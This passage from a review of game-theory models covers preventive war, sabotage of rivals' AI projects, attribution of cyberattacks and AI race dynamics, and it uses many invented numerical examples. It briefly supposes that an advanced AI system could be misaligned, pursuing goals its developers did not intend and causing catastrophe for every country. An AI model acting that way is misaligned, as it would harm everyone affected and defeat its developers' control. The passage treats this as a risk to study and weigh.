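Bas and Coe's model leaves the acquisition of weapons to chance, so it can't show whether the threat of attack would discourage a rival from trying to acquire them. In Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's (2014) model, the rising state decides whether to arm, and the other state observes that decision imperfectly. If the other state observed it perfectly and preferred attacking to accepting an armed rival, the rising state would know that arming meant an attack. It would therefore not arm, and the other state would have no reason to attack. With imperfect observation, the rising state may try to arm unnoticed, and the other state may attack without proof, sometimes hitting a state that was not arming.

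The following numbers are invented to show how this happens.

- Arming costs the riser 2 and brings it 10 if nobody attacks.
- An attack costs the riser 4 and wipes out any gain from arming.
- The other state loses 10 if the riser arms and escapes attack, and any attack costs it 2.
- When the riser arms, the other state finds proof half of the time. When the riser does not arm, there is nothing to find.

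If the riser never armed, the other state would attack only when it had proof of arming, so the riser would gain by arming secretly. But if it always armed, the other state would always attack, and arming would be pointless. In equilibrium, the riser arms one time in three. The other state attacks whenever it has proof, and one time in three when it has none. Half of its attacks hit a riser that was not arming.

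Better monitoring would help both sides. If the other state found proof more than about 57% of the time, the rising state would never arm and the attacks would stop.

Scholars disagree about how often real states make this mistake. Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, argue that mistaken preventive wars are rarer than such models suggest, because a declining state can respond with limited measures and a rising state without hostile aims can show this by holding back. Yoder, in *Hedging for Better Bets*, similarly finds that limited containment can make a rising state's cooperation more believable.

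### Hassling as a substitute for war

Bas and Coe leave limited attacks out of their model. They reason that states would launch them for the same reasons as wars, and that the choice between the two would depend only on which was more cost-effective. In *Hassling*, Schram (2021) treats limited attacks as a separate option and argues that they can prevent a larger war. Hassling slows the rising state, which makes the coming shift in power smaller. The two sides may then reach a bargain that the full shift would have ruled out.

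In the earlier example, B attacked because A's chance of winning was about to jump to 70%. Suppose B can keep that chance at 40% by hassling A in every period, which lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. If A lets B have half the benefit, B is left with 0.4 per period, or 4 in total, as much as it expects from war. A also gets 4, twice what it expects from war, so it would rather put up with the hassling than provoke an invasion.

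The model predicts that the rising rival will survive but grow more slowly than it would if left alone. The hassling has to continue, because the original problem returns as soon as the hassling stops.

Schram's cases include Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor, American operations in Iraq from 1991 to 2003 and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. Full-scale invasions followed in Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022, so hassling may sometimes only postpone a war.

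*Hassling as Money Burning* (Liu 2021) suggests another way hassling could keep the peace. If the low-level fighting would continue even after a larger war, victory is less valuable, so the declining state has less reason to start that war. This might fit a long border conflict, but not the sabotage of a data centre, because an attacker that had won a war could shut the data centre down.

### When better hassling backfires

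Even if hassling can replace war, a state may not benefit from getting better at it, because the rising rival chooses how fast to grow based on how it expects the state to respond.

Suppose the other side attacks only if the riser's growth exceeds a threshold, equal to the losses the other side would suffer by attacking. If the riser knows that the threshold is 4, it grows to 4 and stops. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be 2 or 6, and only the other side knows which. The riser can safely stop at 2, or it can grow to 6 and face a 50% chance of an attack that wipes out its growth and imposes a further penalty, *P*. Growing to 6 yields 3 − 0.5*P* on average, which is more than 2 when *P* is less than 2. The riser therefore risks an attack by growing to 6, rather than the 4 it would choose if it knew the threshold, when *P* is below 2. When *P* is above 2, it stops at 2 and isn't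 attacked.

The higher of the two possible costs also affects the riser's choice. If it rises from 6 to 8, the gamble is worth 4 − 0.5*P*, and the riser takes it whenever *P* is less than 4. The riser is then more willing to gamble whichever cost the attacker has, even though the attacker has become more tolerant only in the high-cost case.

*When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) adds this kind of uncertainty to a model of hassling. The declining state's ability to hassle has a public part, such as aircraft that everyone has seen it use, and a private part, such as a secret cyberweapon or its willingness to use one.

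1. Chance decides whether the declining state's private skill is low or high. The riser knows the odds but not the result.
2. The riser chooses how much to invest in its future strength, and the declining state sees the investment.
3. The declining state goes to war, or chooses how much to hassle, possibly not at all.
4. If there was no war, the declining state offers the riser a share of what they are disputing.
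5. The riser accepts the offer or goes to war with whatever strength it has left.

Each unit of hassling cancels one unit of investment. An amount *h* of hassling costs *h*²/*F*, where *F* measures the declining state's total skill, public and private. Working backwards, the declining state's best level of hassling is *F*/2, and it prefers hassling to war as long as the riser invests no more than

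*t* = ω₁ + ω₂ + *F*/4,

where ω₁ and ω₂ are what a war would cost each side. A state that is good at hassling will therefore tolerate more investment before it goes to war, because it can undo part of the investment cheaply.

The riser does not know *F* exactly. It can invest up to the limit of a less skilled opponent, which is certain to avoid war, or up to the limit of a more skilled one, which leads to war if the opponent turns out to be less skilled. Schram gives two numerical examples in which the declining state does worse when its public skill improves.

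| Example | Public skill | Riser's investment | Chance of war | Declining state's payoff, low private skill | Declining state's payoff, high private skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Before | 0.625 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.525 |
| Predictability | After | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.475 |
| Emboldening | Before | 0.625 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Emboldening | After | 0.825 | 20% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the predictability example, the riser avoids risking war both before and after the public improvement. Before it, the riser limits its investment considerably, because the declining state might have low private skill and so might go to war. The improvement makes private skill less important, so the riser can invest more without risking war. The declining state loses some of the benefit it got from its rival's uncertainty.

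In the emboldening example, the improvement widens the gap between the two limits, and investing up to the higher one becomes worth the risk. The probability of war rises from zero to one in five. Schram thinks Saddam Hussein took this kind of gamble when he turned away weapons inspectors, expecting American air strikes but getting an invasion.

The riser invests more in both examples but doesn't necessarily grow faster. In the predictability example, Schram's formulas imply that the average growth left after hassling falls from 0.25 to 0.225. The declining state is still worse off because it has to do more hassling. A government that looked only at its rival's slower progress would overlook this loss.

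Schram proves that in this model better hassling can hurt the declining state only through predictability or emboldening. Better hassling can also help the declining state, because the rising state might stop investing if the declining state could destroy its investments at almost no cost. This can't happen in the basic model because the rising state pays nothing to invest, though Schram reports that adding a cost leaves the main results intact.

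### When attack has the advantage

New technology can also make attack easier relative to defence. In Fearon's account, this makes peace harder to keep when it increases the advantage of striking first. Suppose A would win 70% of the time if it struck first and 40% of the time if B struck first. If the two sides' combined costs of war are less than 30% of the value of what is at stake, no division of it will make both sides prefer peace to striking first.

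Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large, and thinks they mainly make other disputes harder to settle. He also doubts that two states would fight only because each feared the other would attack, since they should be able to resolve that fear by talking. Rivals who can verify little of what the other says may find this harder than he expects.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, find that states' welfare is highest when defence has a large advantage, lowest in the intermediate range, and somewhat higher again when attack has a large advantage. A shift towards attack therefore does not always leave states worse off.

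In their model, two states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. When defence is strong, a few arms are enough to deter an attack. As attack becomes easier, deterrence takes more arms, which have no other use, until peace breaks down. Wars are worst in the intermediate range. Extra arms improve a state's chances most when attack and defence are evenly matched, so both sides arm heavily and their wars drag on. When attack is much stronger, striking first matters more than having a slightly larger army, and wars are short.

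Invented numbers, fitted to the model's payoffs, show the shape of the curve. In peacetime, each state has resources of 1 per period and half of a disputed benefit worth 0.4, for a total of 1.2. When defence is strong, arms costing 0.1 keep the peace and leave each state with 1.1. In the intermediate range, peace might require arms costing 0.6, which leaves each with 0.6. When attack is strong, the states go to war, and the winner takes everything, worth 2.4, minus the war's cost of 0.4. With an even chance of winning, each state expects 1, before subtracting what it spent on arms.

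The loser gets nothing, which the average does not show. Much of the recovery also comes from the rivalry ending, since the winner no longer needs to arm. Sabotage that defeats neither side would not bring this benefit, and each side could keep sabotaging the other. If AI projects are easy to damage but their owners are hard to conquer, there could therefore be no recovery at all.

Bressler and colleagues themselves urge caution. Governments have often overestimated the advantage of attacking, and many wars that leaders expected to win quickly, such as Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980, lasted years.

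### How well the models fit AI

These models differ in how much each side can see. Schram's hassling game requires the declining state to observe the rising state's investment, while Debs and Monteiro's results depend on partial concealment. AI development has some of both because, according to the LessWrong essay, rivals can observe data centres far more easily than the algorithms running in them. A large building programme fits Schram's model fairly well, while a hidden improvement in training methods is closer to Debs and Monteiro's. A government that feared such an improvement might attack a developer that had not made one.

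Even so, few people doubt that the leading developers are trying to build more capable systems. Rivals don't know how close those developers are to succeeding. Bas and Coe describe the same uncertainty about the early Soviet nuclear programme, which the United States knew about but thought was further from success than it was. Their model probably fits AI development better than one in which rivals don't know whether a developer is trying at all.

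A preventive attack also requires a large and fast shift in power. If AI improves in small steps that each add only a little military strength, the two sides can keep adjusting their bargain, as in the six-step example. The danger arises when leaders expect a jump, for example because they believe a rival's AI will soon take over AI research and accelerate it. In an experiment reported in *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), participants fought fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller.

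War between nuclear-armed states would be so destructive that Fearon's condition would rarely hold. A leader would have to believe that the rival's AI threatened the state's survival, or something close to it. The destructiveness of war makes sabotage more attractive by comparison, but it also weakens the threat of war that restrains the riser in Schram's model. Without any risk of war, the riser would have no reason to limit its investment except the expense.

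It is least clear whether attacks on AI projects would delay them for long. In Fearon's model and in Bas and Coe's, the loser of a war is permanently eliminated from the contest. In Schram's hassling game, each unit of hassling reliably removes a unit of growth. But destroying a data centre may delay a rival by only some months if the model weights, training methods and most of the staff survive. A state whose sabotage achieves so little cannot hassle effectively, whatever its reputation, and may have to choose between accepting the rival's rise and going to war.

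These models apply less easily to firms than to states. Fearon's commitment problem arises because no authority can enforce agreements between states. Two American developers can enforce a contract in court, if competition law allows it, but an American and a Chinese developer have no court that both would trust to enforce a promise about AGI. Firms also can't threaten war, so a firm that wanted to deter a rival's growth by force would need a government to do it.

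All of these models assume that the riser knows who has attacked it. A state that could sabotage a rival's AI project without revealing itself would face a different calculation, and so would the victim in deciding whether to retaliate.

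## Models of retaliation when the attacker may be unknown

Even a victim that knows its attacker may decide that retaliating would harm it too much. If the victim is unsure who attacked, it also risks punishing the wrong party.

### Threats that are costly to carry out

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to retaliate against a nuclear attack. In *Optimal Deterrence*, the political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Marc Kilgour point out that a country that had suffered a limited strike would do better to absorb it than to retaliate and bring on its own destruction.

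Their Deterrence Game is based on Chicken, in which a fight is the worst outcome for both sides. Each side chooses a probability (or level) of attacking first, which they call preemption, and a probability of retaliating if the other side attacks first. Suppose, using invented payoffs, that each side gets 3 if neither attacks. If A attacks and B doesn't retaliate, A gets 4 and B gets 1. If B retaliates, both get 0. When B retaliates with probability *q*, A expects 4(1 − *q*) from attacking, which is less than 3 once *q* is above one quarter. Even a fairly unlikely response is therefore enough to deter A, provided A believes B will retaliate with that probability.

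The game has a deterrence equilibrium, in which neither side attacks and both would retaliate with a high enough probability. It also has preemption equilibria, in which one side attacks and the other gives in. Brams and Kilgour think threats to retaliate make sense only if earlier commitments ensure that they will be carried out, for example through standing orders that leave nobody free to reconsider.

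The threat must also be stronger if a fight might stop early. In *Winding Down if Preemption or Escalation Occurs*, Brams and Kilgour (1987) find that as winding down becomes more likely, the probability of retaliation needed to deter an attack rises at an increasing rate. In the example above, suppose a fight that winds down leaves the attacker with 2 instead of 0. B must then retaliate with a probability of 25% if winding down is impossible, 33% if it has an even chance, and 50% if it is certain. Because hotlines and other ways to end a crisis make a fight less destructive, they also make an attacker less afraid to start one.

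Defences have a similar effect. *Is Nuclear Deterrence Rational, and Will Star Wars Help?* (Brams, 1987) compares the Deterrence Game with a Star Wars Game, named after the American plan for a missile shield, in which each side's defences limit how far the other can preempt or retaliate. Threats can always make mutual restraint stable in the Deterrence Game, but mutual preemption is an equilibrium in the Star Wars Game. The danger is greatest when one side has much better defences than the other.

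An example with the same payoffs shows why. Suppose defences stop 60% of attacks, and a stopped attack has no effect. If A is certain to attack, B expects 2.2 from doing nothing and 2.28 from attacking as well. Without defences, B would have got 1 from doing nothing and 0 from attacking. Defences make a fight mild enough that a side expecting to be attacked would rather attack too than do nothing. Certain retaliation can still deter A here, since A expects 2.28 from starting a fight and 3 from restraint. It fails when the defences are very unequal. If A's attacks get through 90% of the time and B's only 20%, A expects 3.14 from attacking even when B is sure to respond, which is more than the 3 from restraint.

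*Defensive Weapons and Star Wars* models nuclear rivals that face each other repeatedly. It also finds that a shield on only one side makes peace less stable, but its result for shields on both sides is more optimistic, with peace as stable as before. A state that secured its own AI projects and could still sabotage others' would be in the position of the only side with a shield.

Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, asks how a defender should divide a fixed military budget between denial and punishment. A defender much weaker than the aggressor should spend everything on punishment, because a small army has almost no chance of stopping a large one but can still inflict pain. A defender of similar strength should spend everything on denial, and a much stronger one should divide its budget between both. The model assumes that the defender always knows who the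 aggressor is. Without that knowledge, the weak defender would suffer most, because it would have spent its whole budget on punishment and would not know whom to punish.

### How much a report proves

Suppose that either A or B has attacked a third party, C, and that C's intelligence agency names the right attacker 80% of the time. How much C should trust the agency's report also depends on whom C already suspected.

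| | A and B equally likely | A three times as likely as B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a report naming A is right | 80% | 92% |
| Chance that a report naming B is right | 80% | 57% |

In the second column, A carries out 75 of 100 attacks and B carries out 25. The agency correctly names B for 20 of B's attacks and wrongly names B for 15 of A's. Of the 35 reports that name B, 20 are right, which is 57%. The agency is as skilled as before, but A carries out so many attacks that the ones wrongly attributed to B make up a large part of the reports that name B.

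Now suppose that C retaliates only when it is more than 70% sure who attacked. If C suspects A and B equally, it punishes whichever one the agency names, so B is punished for 80% of its attacks. If A is the main suspect, C acts only on reports that name A. B can then attack without risk of punishment, and C punishes A for one in five of B's attacks.

B therefore has a reason to attack more often. It could increase its attacks from 25 to about 43 for every 75 by A before a report naming B became more than 70% reliable.

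### Several suspects

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) builds a full model around this effect, with one defender and any number of potential attackers.

1. Chance gives at most one attacker an opportunity. That attacker privately knows how much it would gain, and decides whether to attack.
2. The defender receives a signal, which may be that nothing unusual has happened. The signal depends on whether there was an attack and who carried it out, but it can mislead.
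3. The defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

Retaliation inflicts a loss of 1 on the party it hits, whether or not that party is guilty. The defender gains *y* by retaliating against the attacker, but gets *y* − 1, which is a loss, by retaliating against anyone else. It therefore retaliates against a suspect when it puts the probability of guilt above 1 − *y*. C's threshold of 70% corresponds to a *y* of 0.3. Because *y* is never negative, a defender certain of the culprit would be willing to retaliate. Baliga and colleagues make this assumption to set aside the question of whether threats to retaliate are credible and study attribution separately.

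An attacker compares its gain with how much an attack would raise its risk of retaliation. If a state faces a 10% risk of being punished when it does not attack and a 40% risk when it does, only the difference of 30 percentage points deters it. A defender who punishes likely suspects on weak evidence narrows this difference, which gives them less reason not to attack.

If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any sign of an attack and suspects the others less. The others then face less retaliation when they attack, so they attack more too. The attackers need not cooperate or know each other. Their attacks are strategic complements only because the same defender has to judge which of them was responsible.

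Baliga and colleagues prove that the game has a single equilibrium, so it does not produce runaway waves of attacks. Suspicion depends on how often each party attacks relative to the others. If all of them attacked twice as often, each would be at least as suspect as before and would face at least as much retaliation.

In the model, attackers also behave more alike than their motives would suggest. The most aggressive attacker is the most suspect, so it attacks only when it has a lot to gain, while less aggressive ones attack more readily because suspicion falls on the most aggressive one. Baliga and colleagues therefore criticise the 2018 American cyber strategy for concentrating on China and Russia. Ignoring other countries encourages them to attack, which makes China and Russia less suspect. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an article for general readers, Baliga, Bueno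 de Mesquita and Wolitzky add that a heavy response to every cyberattack risks hitting the wrong party and escalating into a catastrophic conflict.

Attackers can also create false evidence. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. In the model, the best party to imitate is one that attacks often and is easy to detect and identify, because evidence pointing to it is the most convincing. The leading suspect can also benefit, because the victim hesitates to retaliate when an impostor may be responsible. Baliga and colleagues think this fear helps explain why the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for attacks traced to China.

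### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Attribution can fail in three ways, and Baliga and colleagues give real examples of each. In a false alarm, there was no attack. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database, which turned out to be a test arranged by the party's Michigan branch. In a detection failure, the victim does not notice an attack. Iran long blamed faulty parts, poor engineering or domestic saboteurs for the damage the Stuxnet computer worm did to its uranium centrifuges. In a misidentification, the victim blames the wrong attacker. In 1998 the United States attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to originate, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

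Whether better evidence deters attacks depends on which kind of error it reduces.

| Change in the defender's evidence | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Fewer, or no change |
| Detecting more attacks, all of which point clearly to the culprit | Fewer, or no change |
| Detecting more attacks, with identification as good as before | Fewer, or no change |
| No longer noticing attacks for which the evidence never led to the culprit's punishment | Fewer, or no change |
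| Detecting more attacks that are hard to trace | Can increase |
| Making evidence more precise when it was already strong enough for retaliation | Can increase |

A defender can gain from failing to detect some attacks, because an attack that it detects but cannot trace makes every similar signal harder to interpret. If the United States had been unable to detect teenage hackers, it could have been more confident that an intrusion resembling Iraq's work came from Iraq.

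The opposite change can make a working deterrent fail. In an example with invented numbers, Baliga and colleagues suppose that Israel and Saudi Arabia might each attack Iran, which retaliates when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks, and one of its signals appears only after a Saudi attack. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they produce the same signal as Saudi attacks.

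That signal previously proved Saudi guilt but now leaves Iran only about 38% sure of it, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which begins to attack at every opportunity. More Saudi attacks now produce the signal that previously pointed to Israel, so Iran's confidence in Israeli guilt after that signal falls from 76% to about 62%. Iran then stops retaliating against Israel too, and Israel also attacks whenever it can.

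Greater precision can backfire even with only one suspect. In another of the paper's examples, the United States retaliates two thirds of the time when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, and North Korea attacks 25% of the time. The United States then discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. It always retaliates when it finds the code, but when the code is missing, it thinks a false alarm is more likely than before and retaliates less readily. As a result, North Korea's rate of attack rises to 33%.

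Both examples require attackers to know how good the defender's evidence is. An improvement in that evidence can only help the defender if it stays secret. A government that publishes its attribution successes to deter attackers may therefore also reveal which attacks it cannot trace.

The defender can do better by committing to a policy in advance, because it then takes into account the future attacks that retaliation prevents. All attackers then attack less, but the best policy does not increase retaliation after every signal. In one example, a defender without a commitment retaliates half of the time, whether the evidence is clear or ambiguous, and the attacker attacks at every opportunity. With a commitment, the defender ignores ambiguous evidence and retaliates three quarters of the time after clear evidence, and an attacker with little to gain stops attacking. The policy should also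 focus on the attackers that are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive.

In the model, adding a more destructive means of retaliation always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because an unsure defender may use the milder weapon instead of the stronger one. This part of the model leaves out how the other side would respond to retaliation, so it is a poor guide for nuclear-armed rivals.

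### Attacks that the victim chooses to tolerate

Victims sometimes know who attacked them and do nothing. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) explains this with a "blame game" between an attacker and a victim. The attacker is vulnerable if the victim can hurt it by blaming it, through either a counterattack or exposure. The victim may or may not know whether the attacker is vulnerable. Staying silent harms the victim, for example by angering the public. Blaming an invulnerable attacker also harms the victim, because it shows that the victim is powerless or provokes another attack.

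A victim that is unsure blames the attacker when the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds

*v*\* = (*C* − *n*)/(*g* + *C*),

where *g* is the gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, *C* is the cost of blaming an invulnerable one and *n* is the cost of silence. If *g* is 2, *C* is 4 and *n* is 1, the victim needs to be more than 50% sure. If public anger raises *n* to 2.5, it needs to be only 25% sure. The pressure to respond can therefore lead a government to make accusations on weaker evidence.

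A victim that knows its attacker is invulnerable will accuse it only if staying silent would be worse for the victim. Edwards and colleagues think this explains why Syria did not immediately acknowledge Israel's 2007 strike on its reactor. Syria probably knew who was responsible, but it had no good way to punish Israel, and making an accusation it couldn't act on would have made it look weak.

An invulnerable attacker always attacks in this game, however good the victim's evidence is, so better attribution can deter only attackers that have something to lose. A state with hardly any AI projects would have little to fear from having them sabotaged in return, so a leading developer's government would need another way to hurt it. But Edwards and colleagues do find that better evidence for both sides can remove one reason to attack first. A state that cannot tell whether its rival is vulnerable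 is a likely victim, and it may attack first because it has little to lose.

### Boasting about the ability to retaliate

A defender might try to deter attacks by announcing how strongly it can respond. That strength is hard to prove with cyberweapons, because demonstrating one can reveal the software flaw it depends on. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, a RAND working paper (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019), studies claims that a defender can make without any sacrifice and that nobody can verify. The defender has either a high or a low ability to retaliate, and tells the attacker, truthfully or not, which one it has. The attacker then decides whether to attack, and the defender sees imperfect evidence before deciding whether to retaliate.

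The defender cannot always be honest in equilibrium. If the attacker believed every claim, a weak defender would also claim to be strong. But claims that are true more often than not can still reduce attacks and leave the defender better off.

Welburn and colleagues also find an equilibrium in which the defender benefits from provoking more attacks, which they call "anti-deterrence". The defender's claims lead the attacker to strike more often when the defender is strong and can respond well. Because more of the suspected attacks are then real, the defender also punishes an innocent party less often. This result depends on the payoffs and assumes that successful retaliation offsets part of the damage. It would not apply to an AI developer that would lose the race after one successful attack.

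### When a training run fails

Suppose an AI developer spends months training a new system and the run fails. The chips may have overheated, the software may have contained an error, or a rival may have tampered with either. Edwards and colleagues note that attackers can disguise a digital attack as an accident or incompetence. The developer must first determine whether the failure was sabotage, then who was responsible, and finally whether retaliation is worthwhile.

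Ordinary faults act as false alarms, and Welburn and colleagues' model shows how they protect a saboteur. In a version where the attacker already knows the defender's strength, and where certain retaliation would be enough to deter it, the attacker strikes with probability

*fw*/(*sr* + *fw*).

For a training run, *f* is the chance that the run fails without sabotage, *s* is the chance that it fails if sabotaged, *r* is the owner's gain from punishing a saboteur, and *w* is its loss from punishing someone innocent. The rival sabotages runs just often enough that, after a failure, the owner is indifferent between retaliating and doing nothing. If *s* is 0.8, *r* is 0.5 and *w* is 1, the rival sabotages 20% of runs when 10% of untouched runs fail, and 50% when 40% of untouched runs fail. More reliable equipment would therefore reduce sabotage as well as accidents.

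An investigation can help separate sabotage from faults, but the errors at each step compound. Suppose that sabotage causes 10 out of 100 failures, and that investigators flag 80% of the sabotaged runs and 10% of the others. They flag 8 sabotaged runs and 9 faulty ones, so a flagged failure is sabotage only 47% of the time. Investigators then name one of two equally likely suspects, and when there was a saboteur, they name the right one 80% of the time. The chance that the named suspect sabotaged the run is 80% of 47%, or about 38%.

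An owner that must be 70% certain of sabotage before retaliating would do nothing. With the same investigators, it would retaliate only if it had expected nearly half of its failures to be sabotage before the investigation began. A developer with no history of being attacked would probably expect a much smaller share, as Iran did with its centrifuges.

The risk of escalation raises the confidence an owner needs before retaliating. Suppose that punishing the right party gains the owner 3 and punishing the wrong one loses it 7, so that it must be at least 70% sure who attacked. If retaliating against either party also carries an expected loss of 1 from escalation, the threshold rises to 80%. If that loss is 3, the owner gains nothing by retaliating even when it is certain who attacked. The owner may also be a company that depends on its government to act. After North Korean hackers attacked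 Sony Pictures in 2014, the United States had no comparable target in North Korea, and it responded with a public accusation and largely symbolic sanctions.

All of these difficulties help a saboteur that only wants to delay a project, but they are a problem for a state that wants to deter its rival with the threat of sabotage, because the rival has to understand what happened and who did it.

| The owner's question | A saboteur that wants delay | A state that wants its threat known |
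|---|---|---|
| Was it sabotage? | Gains if the owner blames a fault, since it can strike again | Loses if the owner blames a fault, since the owner repairs it and carries on |
| Who did it? | Gains if the owner suspects someone else | Loses if the owner suspects someone else, since the owner does not learn whose demands to meet |
| Is retaliation worthwhile? | Can rely on doubt to avoid it | Must be able to withstand it or deter it |

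The state could admit responsibility, but the owner may not believe it. Taking credit carries little risk if the owner is unlikely to retaliate, so a state that cannot sabotage anything could claim to have caused every failed run. To prove its claim, the real attacker might have to reveal how it got in, and the owner could then close that route. It could instead describe the attack in advance, but this would give the owner a chance to stop it.

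A private message to the rival's government might work better than a public claim. The rival would learn whom to fear, but without the public anger that makes silence damaging in the blame game, so it could more easily back down or let the attack pass. Other states would not learn from the example, however, so the sender would have to threaten each of them separately.

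## Models built for the race to advanced AI

Since 2025, researchers have also modeled the AI race itself. In most of these models, a country chooses only how fast to develop AI and cannot interfere with its rival's project. The models are still relevant to sabotage because they show when a rival would slow down voluntarily and what a country might gain by delaying its rival.

These models add a danger that ordinary arms races mostly lack. An advanced AI system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the harm could fall on every country, including the one that built it. In the models, this danger restrains both sides only if one side's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely.

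### A danger greater than the prize

In the RAND study named after the prisoner's dilemma, Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon model two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace of AI development. The accelerated pace gives less priority to reducing risk. Neither country sees the other's choice, and exactly one of them develops AGI. That country benefits more, but the other also benefits by adopting the technology.

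Suppose, with invented numbers, that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to win, and a country that accelerates alone is certain to win. An AGI built at the accelerated pace causes an expected harm of *C* to each country.

| | B keeps to the baseline | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the baseline | 6, 6 | 2 − *C*, 10 − *C* |
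| A accelerates | 10 − *C*, 2 − *C* | 6 − *C*, 6 − *C* |

If B accelerates, A suffers the harm *C* either way, so A does better by accelerating too. If B keeps to the baseline, A gains 4 in expected prizes by accelerating but loses *C*. When *C* is between zero and 4, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries accelerate. When *C* is above 4, it is a coordination game, in which both keeping to the baseline and both accelerating are equilibria. The RAND study likewise finds that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived harm from AGI exceeds the first-mover advantage, although countries may still accelerate.

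A greater danger also reduces how much A must trust B in order to cooperate. In this example, A keeps to the baseline if it thinks the probability that B will accelerate is below (*C* − 4)/*C*, which is about 33% when *C* is 6 and 60% when *C* is 10.

The study assumes that both countries hold the same beliefs about the danger. If A instead puts *C* at 10 and B puts it at 2, B accelerates whatever A does. A foresees this and accelerates too, despite its greater fear. Persuading one government that AGI is dangerous may therefore not slow either country unless its rival is persuaded too.

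### A race in which the danger cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that even an enormous catastrophe would not deter the race. Two players are working towards AGI, and each decides when to deploy it. The prize is worth *V*, which changes unpredictably over time, and deployment costs *I*. With probability π the system is safe, in which case the player that deployed it (the leader) keeps a share 1 − *S* of the prize and the follower gets *S*. Otherwise, a catastrophe costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

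- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A player deploys as soon as leading is better than following. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both payoffs, so it disappears when we set them equal. This leaves (1 − 2*S*)π*V* = *I*, and the value of AGI at which players start to deploy is

*V*ₚ = *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π].

Deployment is worthwhile in its own right only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires *V* to exceed

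*V*ₛ = [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)π].

Between these two thresholds, a player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

Suppose that *I* is 10, that the winner takes everything (*S* = 0) and that the system is as likely to be safe as not (π = 0.5). Players deploy once AGI is worth 20, however bad the catastrophe would be. Deployment is worthwhile only above 120 if *D* is 100, and only above 220 if *D* is 200. Doubling the catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region from 100 to 200. (Proposition 3 in Tan's May 2026 draft states this with the sign reversed, as growth in *V*ₚ − *V*ₛ. The gap that grows is *V*ₛ − *V*ₚ.)

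The danger can even speed up deployment if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose *D* is 100 and a developer thinks it has a 50% chance of deploying safely and its rival has a 40% chance. Deploying first then seems to reduce the developer's expected harm by 10, which exactly offsets its costs, so it would deploy as soon as AGI had any value. Tan calls this reduction the "saviour premium" and points to AI company leaders who have justified joining the race by citing their higher safety standards.

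#### If neither side deploys

Tan's result depends on the follower's payoff, which assumes that the rival has deployed, so waiting offers no protection. But if neither player deploys, there is no catastrophe. Suppose *V* is 70 and *D* is 100, which is inside the suicide region, and each player has an even chance of being first if both try to deploy.

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −50, −25 |
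| A deploys | −25, −50 | −37.5, −37.5 |

A does better by deploying if it expects B to deploy, as Tan finds, and by waiting if it expects B to wait. This is another coordination game, and the size of the catastrophe now matters. With these numbers, A deploys only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to deploy. If *D* is 200, the threshold rises to about 86%.

Tan answers that the model describes a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. That could be true of a rival that has irrevocably committed itself or does not believe in the danger. But in the model the rival has the same payoffs and would also lose by deploying, so its only reason to go ahead is the fear that the other side will.

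Tan's comparison with a nuclear standoff supports this objection. The nuclear case differs only in that the side that waits survives. Its threshold for a first strike is [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π, the same as *V*ₛ when the winner takes everything, so a greater catastrophe does deter attack. Tan also accepts that reliable monitoring could restore caution if it showed that the rival was far from being able to deploy, though it could set off a last-minute sprint if it showed that the rival was close.

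*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, assumes that nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. Suppose that winning has value *W*, a catastrophe does harm *D*, and whoever builds the system loses control of it with probability *q*. Breaking a mutual pause is then a mistake when *qD* is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*, or equivalently when *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If the catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, breaking the pause is a mistake at any risk above 10%. The harm from losing the race does not affect this threshold, but it does affect how certain each side must be that the other will keep to the pause.

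#### Changing the payoffs

Tan proposes two ways to eliminate the suicide region. The first is for the winner to share the prize. In the example with *D* at 100, the region disappears if the follower gets about 45% of the prize. The second is for developers to post a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice *D*, because the leader's decision puts both players at risk, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still make early deployment less attractive.

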